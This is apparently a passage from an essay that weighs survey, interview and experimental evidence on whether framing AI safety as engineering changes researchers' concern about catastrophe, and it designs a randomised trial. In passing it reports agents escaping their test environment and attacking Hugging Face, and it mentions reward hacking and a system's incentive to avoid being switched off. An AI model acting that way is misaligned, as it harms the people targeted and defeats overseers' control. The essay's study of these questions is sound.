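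It is less clear which risks respondents wanted safety research to address. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. If the same people answered both that question and the one about safety research, at least 26 per cent wanted more safety research without being that concerned about badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. A researcher may put that risk at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still name something else as the main concern.

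### How an average can move when nobody changes

Even if the definition had stayed the same, support could have risen from 47 to 68 per cent without any researcher changing their mind. Suppose the field had 1,000 members in 2016, 470 of whom wanted more priority for safety, and that all of them stayed and kept their opinions. If 3,000 researchers joined by 2019, and 2,250 of them wanted more priority for safety, the total in favour would be 2,720 out of 4,000, or 68 per cent.

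| | Researchers | Want more priority for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in 2016 | 1,000 | 470 | 47% |
| Newcomers by 2019 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 75% |
| Everyone in 2019 | 4,000 | 2,720 | 68% |

The newcomers may have chosen machine learning when lecturers and journalists were already discussing its dangers. Like the young voters of 1936, they have no earlier opinion as researchers to compare with their present one. To find out whether the framing influenced them, an investigator would need to know what they thought as students, and no survey of published authors covers that.

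The same arithmetic can hide conversions. Suppose 200 people in a field of 1,000 are concerned about catastrophe, and the framing leads 100 of the others to become concerned. If 1,000 newcomers then arrive, of whom 100 are concerned, the total is 400 out of 2,000. The share is still 20 per cent, so a survey would show no change. This is another reason to treat the steady median from 2016 to 2022 as only weak evidence that the framing didn't change minds.

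An investigator could partly separate these possibilities by asking respondents when they entered the field and comparing those who entered before 2016 across several surveys. If the older group's average stayed the same while the field's average rose, newcomers would more likely explain the rise. But some of the older group leave the field between surveys, and those who remain in 2024 may never have been typical of the group.

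### Safety researchers and everyone else in 2025

Comparing safety researchers with their colleagues at a single date avoids the problem of a changing field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* makes this comparison. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Only 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers among them had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which Field also gives as an affiliation.

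Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages before they read anything about AI risk.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
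| Existing machine learning methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gaps are large, but the group of safety researchers is tiny. Field puts it at 9.3 per cent of the 111 respondents, which would be about ten people. However, all nine averages published for the group are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), so they probably come from seven people. So few people, most of whom attended the same fellowship, can't tell us much about safety researchers in general.

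The last statement in the table also shows how much the results depend on wording. Among all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and an investigator who used only the first statement would count all of these respondents as concerned.

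Field's questions about familiarity are more informative about the engineering framing. They covered scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Nine years after the paper, 58 per cent of respondents, and 63 per cent of academics, had never heard of scalable oversight or had heard only the name. The phrase may be less familiar than the problem, since a researcher can work on learning from occasional human feedback without calling it scalable oversight. Still, when so many researchers don't know the term, it seems unlikely that the paper changed opinion across the field by being widely read.

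Instrumental convergence is the second step in Bostrom's argument. In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so by Field's detailed results, the 21 per cent in the paper's summary is too low.

Safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than the academics and engineers did, and they were more worried. They may have learned the concepts before they became worried, like Ben, or afterwards, like Anna. A fellowship that chose worried applicants and then taught them the vocabulary would produce the same pattern. Field recorded familiarity and belief in the same questionnaire, so the answers fit all three explanations equally well.

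### What people say brought them in

Surveys can also ask people in the field how they got there. Asya, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, describes two surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team approached people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers.

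Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent effective altruism conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was a main influence for 37 people (11 per cent) and Nick Bostrom's for 12 (4 per cent). Technical training was named much less often. Seven people named one of two machine learning bootcamps run by the safety organisation Redwood Research, and six named SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. *Concrete Problems* isn't on the published list, but the list leaves out answers with fewer than five mentions.

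These figures record what people considered important, not the order in which it happened, so they don't show what share had met arguments about catastrophe before doing any safety work. A respondent who named a university group and a bootcamp might have discussed extinction in the group and then learned to code at the bootcamp, or gone to the bootcamp out of curiosity and joined the group later.

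Asya also asked several people whose work she admired for their own stories, which do give an order. Five of the people whose stories she published went on to technical safety work or training:

- Marius was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and studied machine learning to prepare for safety research.
- Gabe received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, as a first-year student, and talked about the subject over dinner every week before he went to a bootcamp.
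- Ryan had read Yudkowsky at school, turned to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*, and then took a safety course.
- Max decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. He learned practical machine learning later.
- Adam had always thought superintelligence would be frightening but expected it after his death. A student reading group and the progress of language models convinced him that the problem was urgent, and then he applied to MATS.

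All five had thought about very advanced AI before they did safety research, and none of them started with an ordinary engineering fault. Anna would fit in easily among them. Adam is the most interesting case because he changed his mind about whether the problem was urgent, but he did so before his technical work and for reasons more like Chloe's than Ben's. The language model Claude wrote these stories as summaries of people's recollections, with light editing, and recollections of old opinions can be wrong in either direction.

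Neither the survey nor the stories were likely to find many people like Ben. Asya's team wanted to evaluate its own grants and sampled the people those grants were meant to help, so control engineers with NSF awards were unlikely to receive the questionnaire. She uses the results to argue that such programmes work, and 60 per cent of the 2023 respondents named one that her team was funding.

The bias could be large. Suppose that 1,000 people have entered the field, half through these networks and half through ordinary engineering, and that 90 per cent of the first half and 20 per cent of the second had prior concern. The true share is then 55 per cent. If a survey reaches 300 people from the networks and only 30 of the engineers, the share among its respondents will be about 84 per cent. An investigator who applied that figure to the whole field would estimate that the framing could have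 converted only about 160 previously unconcerned entrants, when there were 450.

Field's safety researchers came from the same networks. In another of the stories, Catherine joined an effective altruism group at Oxford, where arguing with friends about AI safety got her interested in it. She then applied to the Cambridge fellowship, under its earlier name, because someone in the group told her to. If other fellows came by that route, their answers to Field's questionnaire would reflect beliefs they already held as well as anything they learned at the fellowship.

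### Following the same researchers

A panel, in which the same people answer the same questions at several dates, would remove newcomers from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues came close to having one, because some of the people they contacted in 2019 had also taken part in the survey in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared. But the figures of 47 and 68 per cent compare the two sets of respondents as groups, and Zhang and colleagues recommended panel studies of changing attitudes as future work.

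The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked members in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert estimate was 62 per cent. Recent rounds covered other subjects, including robotics and AI research, so a member's successive answers don't necessarily show whether their concern changed. A large industrial accident would also count as such an event, so Elif could expect one without fearing for humanity.

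Repeating such questions in later years could show whether individual members become more worried. But a first answer in 2026 comes ten years too late to be a baseline for researchers who read *Concrete Problems* when it came out. The people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 are more useful, because each person's two answers about extremely bad outcomes could be compared, allowing for the changed wording. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy and withheld the individual results because outsiders could identify people in such a small field, so someone with access to both sets of answers would have to make the comparison.

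## Before-and-after measurements and experiments

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, questioned the same people before and after a public lecture there on the evening of 11 March 2026. They reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

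Before and after the event, attendees gave anonymous estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 chose the same range again. These figures are rough because people chose from seven ranges, so a move from 39 to 41 per cent would count as a rise of 20 points.

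The second questionnaire alone would make the evening look far more persuasive than it was. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the 89 put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, but 57 per cent had already done so before Soares began, so the net change was about seven people. Attendees also said whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that made extinction risk from AI a global priority. Only about six people did not already agree with it, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a net gain of about two people.

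Changes from the baseline also differed by familiarity with the subject. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, although all the familiarity groups had started from similar estimates. The experts may already have heard the arguments. But ten people are too few to establish much, and Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour's discussion may have changed people's sense of how much they had known beforehand.

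They found no significant difference between the 25 attendees from universities and the 64 others. We can learn little from this about machine learning researchers, because the 25 could be students or staff in any subject, and with a group that small, even a large difference might not be statistically significant.

### What a comparison group would have added

People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, but random variation would move about as many answers down as up, so it is a poor explanation for a split of 29 to 6. Social pressure is a better explanation, because the attendees saw the question again just after spending an hour with a man who hoped they would be more worried. A comparison group that heard a lecture on black holes would show how much answers change just from asking twice. It would not separate social pressure from persuasion, because that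 audience would not know which answer the speaker wanted. Removing the pressure would require someone unconnected with the event to ask both groups again months later.

The audience had also chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and their average estimate before it was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If unimpressed people tended to leave early, the matched answers exaggerate the effect.

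News items have produced larger shifts. *AI X-risk in the News*, a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness, reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw coverage from *The Economist*. This study also had no comparison group that read about something else.

### Randomised studies of the public

In a randomised experiment, participants are assigned their reading at random, so any differences between groups in temperament, earlier reading or anything else that affects belief should be due to chance. The largest such study of AI risk is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential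 risks, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is about the change we would see if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't move. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within days.

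The group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment that read about immediate harms comes closest to testing the engineering framing, because its responses could show whether reading about ordinary problems makes people worry about catastrophic ones. But Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and their article doesn't estimate the effect of reading about present harms on worry about extinction. Their data are online, so someone could calculate it. The result would still be about members of the public reading about deepfakes, whose situation differs from that of a doctoral student trying to stop a robot from exploiting flaws in its reward function.

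In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts, seven or eight pages each, and questioned people before and after they read them. They mainly compared passages that described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", with versions that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, and afterwards viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to catastrophic concern, whether humans might lose control of AI.

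The loss of confidence in testing may not be an effect of the reading. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves, and they looked only at the change within the Doomsday group. If the later questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The result on society is firmer because that question was the same both times. The weak effect of wording also does not carry over to the engineering framing, because *Concrete Problems* did more than rephrase Bostrom's argument. It left out extinction and offered different examples.

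Other studies measure which messages people prefer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would most and least move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* found that the public preferred the phrase "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "longtermism". But a person can like a message, or even sign a petition because of it, without changing their beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, remark that people already in AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger. If that is right, many people who entered the field resemble Anna.

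One campaign study tested a sequence like the one the engineering framing is supposed to set off. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that used a script written by the consultancy. The script began with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe. Engagious expected the familiar problems to make catastrophe more credible. This fell short in July, when the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants now found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified.

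Describing a fault in a real system seems to have worked where the general complaints did not, which is encouraging for the idea behind Ben's story. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, did not assign people to versions at random, and does not report the number of participants or their scores. Participants in the July round also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, as Elif might.

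### What researchers prefer to read

Studies of machine learning researchers are much smaller. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, asked 28 researchers with papers at leading conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field and disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had recommended the engineering framing to MIRI in 2014. The least popular were essays by Cotra and Carlsmith that argue more directly for existential risk.

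Gates and Burns asked how much people liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it had changed their minds. A commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until the last of its four posts, so an article on a different subject could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched a talk by Gates on alignment would at least learn the main arguments. A third thought gentle material might make researchers more receptive to those arguments a few months or a year later, or lead them to work the arguments out themselves. This is essentially the claim made for the engineering framing, and a further reply acknowledged that nobody had the data to settle it.

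Interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022 provide a little evidence about lasting effects. The interviewer directly presented arguments about advanced AI, including the argument that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. The interviews also used the explicit argument that engineering agendas leave out.

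### "AI accidents" or "AI risk"

A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists proposed that people in AI safety talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", borrowing the definition from *Concrete Problems*. The term would cover a self-driving car crash, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and Bostrom's paperclip factory. Sceptics and people worried about AI could then agree that accidents are bad and disagree only about how large they might get. Newcomers could start with small accidents and move in believable steps to the largest.

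One reader suggested trying both terms in the next survey of AI researchers, which would be easy because the survey software could randomly show each term to half the respondents. Another replied that researchers already worry about accidents in the narrow sense, so they might approve of preventing "AI accidents" while thinking only of self-driving cars. The 2019 survey that redefined safety research as work on robustness and reliability had much the same problem.

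Suppose researchers ask half of a survey's respondents whether "AI accidents" deserve more research and the other half whether "AI risk" does, and 80 per cent of the first group agree but only 50 per cent of the second. To find out whether the word changed any beliefs, the researchers would also have to ask everyone the same question about a specific outcome, such as human extinction, and ask what sort of accident they had in mind. If both halves gave extinction the same probability, the word "accidents" would have increased agreement without increasing concern. It might even reassure people because, as one critic on the forum observed, an accident sounds like a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the fear is that a very capable system will do exactly what its designers specified.

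Nobody seems to have run this test, and none of the studies above randomly assigned machine learning researchers to material that frames AI safety as engineering and then measured their concern about catastrophe.

### A study that would test the claim

The missing study would first recruit machine learning researchers who have never published on safety or held a safety post or grant. Doctoral students in their first two years would be best, since they are still choosing topics. Some will have encountered the engineering framing, though Field's survey suggests that many have not. To identify them, the investigator could ask which papers they know from a long list, with *Concrete Problems* in the middle.

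The next step is a private baseline survey, taken before participants encounter the framing. An organisation outside their universities and companies would keep the names and ask participants for the probability that AI causes extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and whether the problem deserves work now. The survey should mix these questions with others on computing costs and peer review so that its purpose is less obvious. Participants who are already concerned can stay in the study, but their results need a separate analysis because the framing can only prompt them to act on a concern they already hold.

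A computer would then assign each participant at random to one of three readings:

- engineering material, with problems like those in *Concrete Problems* and examples from current systems
- material on the same problems that explicitly connects them with catastrophe
- technical reading of similar length and difficulty on an unrelated subject, such as data compression

Dan Hendrycks more or less wrote the first two in his 2021 agenda and the newsletter comment explaining it. An editor could turn them into two versions of one text with the same author and technical content, so that any difference in their effect could not be due to a famous name or a better example. One commenter on Gates and Burns's study suspected that the authors' status had influenced its ratings.

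One group would read about data compression instead of safety and otherwise do everything the others do, because being in a study can itself change people's answers. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether stories written with an AI make distant policy risks feel close, similarly gave its comparison group a placebo that used the same kind of writing interface.

They would also show how many people appear to change for statistical reasons. Anyone who gives an unusually low answer one day is likely to give a slightly higher one the next, so a group selected for its lack of concern will move towards the average even if nobody has changed their mind. *Just the Facts* (2026) had to rule out a similar shift in the opposite direction, because its participants were selected for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by only 1.40 points among those who talked to an AI about something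 unrelated, while it fell in the treated groups even among the strongest believers. A statistical shift towards the average was therefore an unlikely explanation for the treated groups' results.

The investigator would measure belief, choice of topic and public statements separately, straight after the reading and again after one and two years.

| Outcome | Straight after reading | After one and two years |
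|---|---|---|
| Belief | Confidential questionnaire | The same questions, from the same outside organisation |
| Choice of topic | Which of several workshops the participant asks to attend | New papers, posts and grant applications |
| Public statements | Willingness to discuss AI risk under their own name | Talks, blog posts and signed letters |

Someone who does not know what each participant read should code the papers and statements. If the engineering group published more on safety than the data compression group but was no more worried, the framing would have produced people like Elif or given people like Anna something to work on. If the engineering group signed more letters but held the same private beliefs as the data compression group, it would have more people like David.

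The analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, even those who never opened the reading. People who finish a text about extinction may be unusually receptive to it, so comparing only those who finished would reintroduce the selection bias that random assignment removed.

### How many researchers it would need

Suppose 10 per cent of initially unconcerned researchers would become concerned within two years anyway, and engineering material raises this to 15 per cent. In the notation used earlier, *p*₀ is 0.10 and *p*₁ is 0.15. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

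*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which allows a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. The bracketed sum is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so *n* is about 680 people per group, or about 2,040 for all three readings.

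Those are people who start out unconcerned and still answer two years later. If 30 per cent drop out, the study has to begin with about 2,900 unconcerned researchers. At the 10 per cent response rate of AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, it would have to invite 29,000 researchers, about 9,000 more than AI Impacts could find at six leading venues. It would have to invite even more to replace respondents who already work on safety or already worry.

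The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 10 would take fewer than 200 people per group, but distinguishing 12 per cent from 10 would take more than 3,800. The figure of 680 also depends on the investigator naming one main comparison in advance, presumably engineering material against unrelated reading. Testing all three pairs with equal weight, and correcting for the added chance of a false positive, would raise it to about 910.

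Measuring a change in average opinion takes fewer people than measuring how many became concerned. *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people per group, enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of just under a quarter of a standard deviation. But average concern can rise because many unconcerned people become slightly less dismissive, even if none of them becomes concerned, so it makes sense to report both the average change and the number of people who became concerned.

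Suppose the full study finds 102 converts among 680 engineering readers and 68 among the data compression readers. The framing would then account for a net 34 conversions. Nobody could tell which 34 they were, because the 102 would include both Ben and Chloe.

### Years of work, and two years of news

An hour's reading is a poor substitute for Ben's three years of work on reward hacking. A null result would show that reading about such problems changes few minds, but not whether working on them does. Universities could test the effect of working on them more directly by randomly assigning projects to master's students who are willing to take either kind. Half would spend a term trying to stop an agent from cheating on its reward, and the other half would work on image compression. A term is still much shorter than a career, and students who share a laboratory will talk, which would reduce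 the difference between the groups. The experiment would also need many universities to find 680 students for each kind of project.

The baseline questionnaire might change minds too. A student who has never considered the probability of human extinction may go home and look it up. The data compression readers would answer the same questions, so this wouldn't by itself bias the comparison, but it could change how the readings affect people. To check, the investigator could let a randomly chosen part of each group skip the baseline and compare their later answers with those of the rest of the group.

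News during the study is harder to manage. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes surveys since December 2022 that ask people to name three possible causes of human extinction and count how many mention AI. When public awareness is changing, it will also change in every group of a two-year study. Randomising should spread the news evenly between the groups, so it would not create a false effect, but it could make a real one harder to detect. If events raised the share of converts to 45 per cent among data compression readers and 50 per cent among engineering readers, detecting the same gap of five points would take about 1,560 people per group.

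News may also change how the text affects readers. An engineering reader who hears that agents broke out of a test environment may recognise a problem she has studied, and take it more or less seriously than someone new to the subject. A study that began this autumn would therefore measure the framing's effect on people who already know about Hugging Face, whereas people who read the same text in 2016 had seen little besides AlphaGo.

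### Whether to tell participants who is paying

The most likely sponsor is a foundation that fears a catastrophe and wants to know whether engineering agendas change researchers' minds. If participants know this, some will give the answers they think the foundation wants, and others will resist. Gates thought participants in the ratings study could easily work out that its organisers supported AI safety. But a sponsor that hides its fear of catastrophe from participants is doing what critics accuse the agendas of doing to readers.

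The experiment could measure how much it matters whether readers know the sponsor's motive. One study in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides a design to follow. Before talking to a language model that was trying to change their views, some people got no warning, some got a general warning, and some also learned the model's specific motives. Half of the engineering readers could likewise learn at the start that the sponsor hopes such work will reduce the risk of extinction. If only the uninformed half became more worried, the effect would depend on readers not knowing why the framing was chosen.

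This would still leave half of them uninformed, and for longer than in most psychology experiments. The last questionnaire comes after two years, and by then a student may have chosen a thesis topic because of what she read. An ethics committee might accept the delay if participants agreed beforehand that the investigators would withhold some of the study's purpose until it ended. It would be better to name the sponsor and explain its reasons on everyone's consent form, even though the effect may be smaller. The links between *Concrete Problems* and worries about catastrophe were public from the start, so a study with informed readers would also be closer to the original case.

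In the discussion of Gates and Burns's study, one commenter was alarmed at choosing arguments because they convince people, since this works equally well for false conclusions. The same objection applies to using the results of this experiment. If 15 per cent of the engineering readers became concerned, a funder would have learned how to make researchers worry, but not whether the worry is justified.
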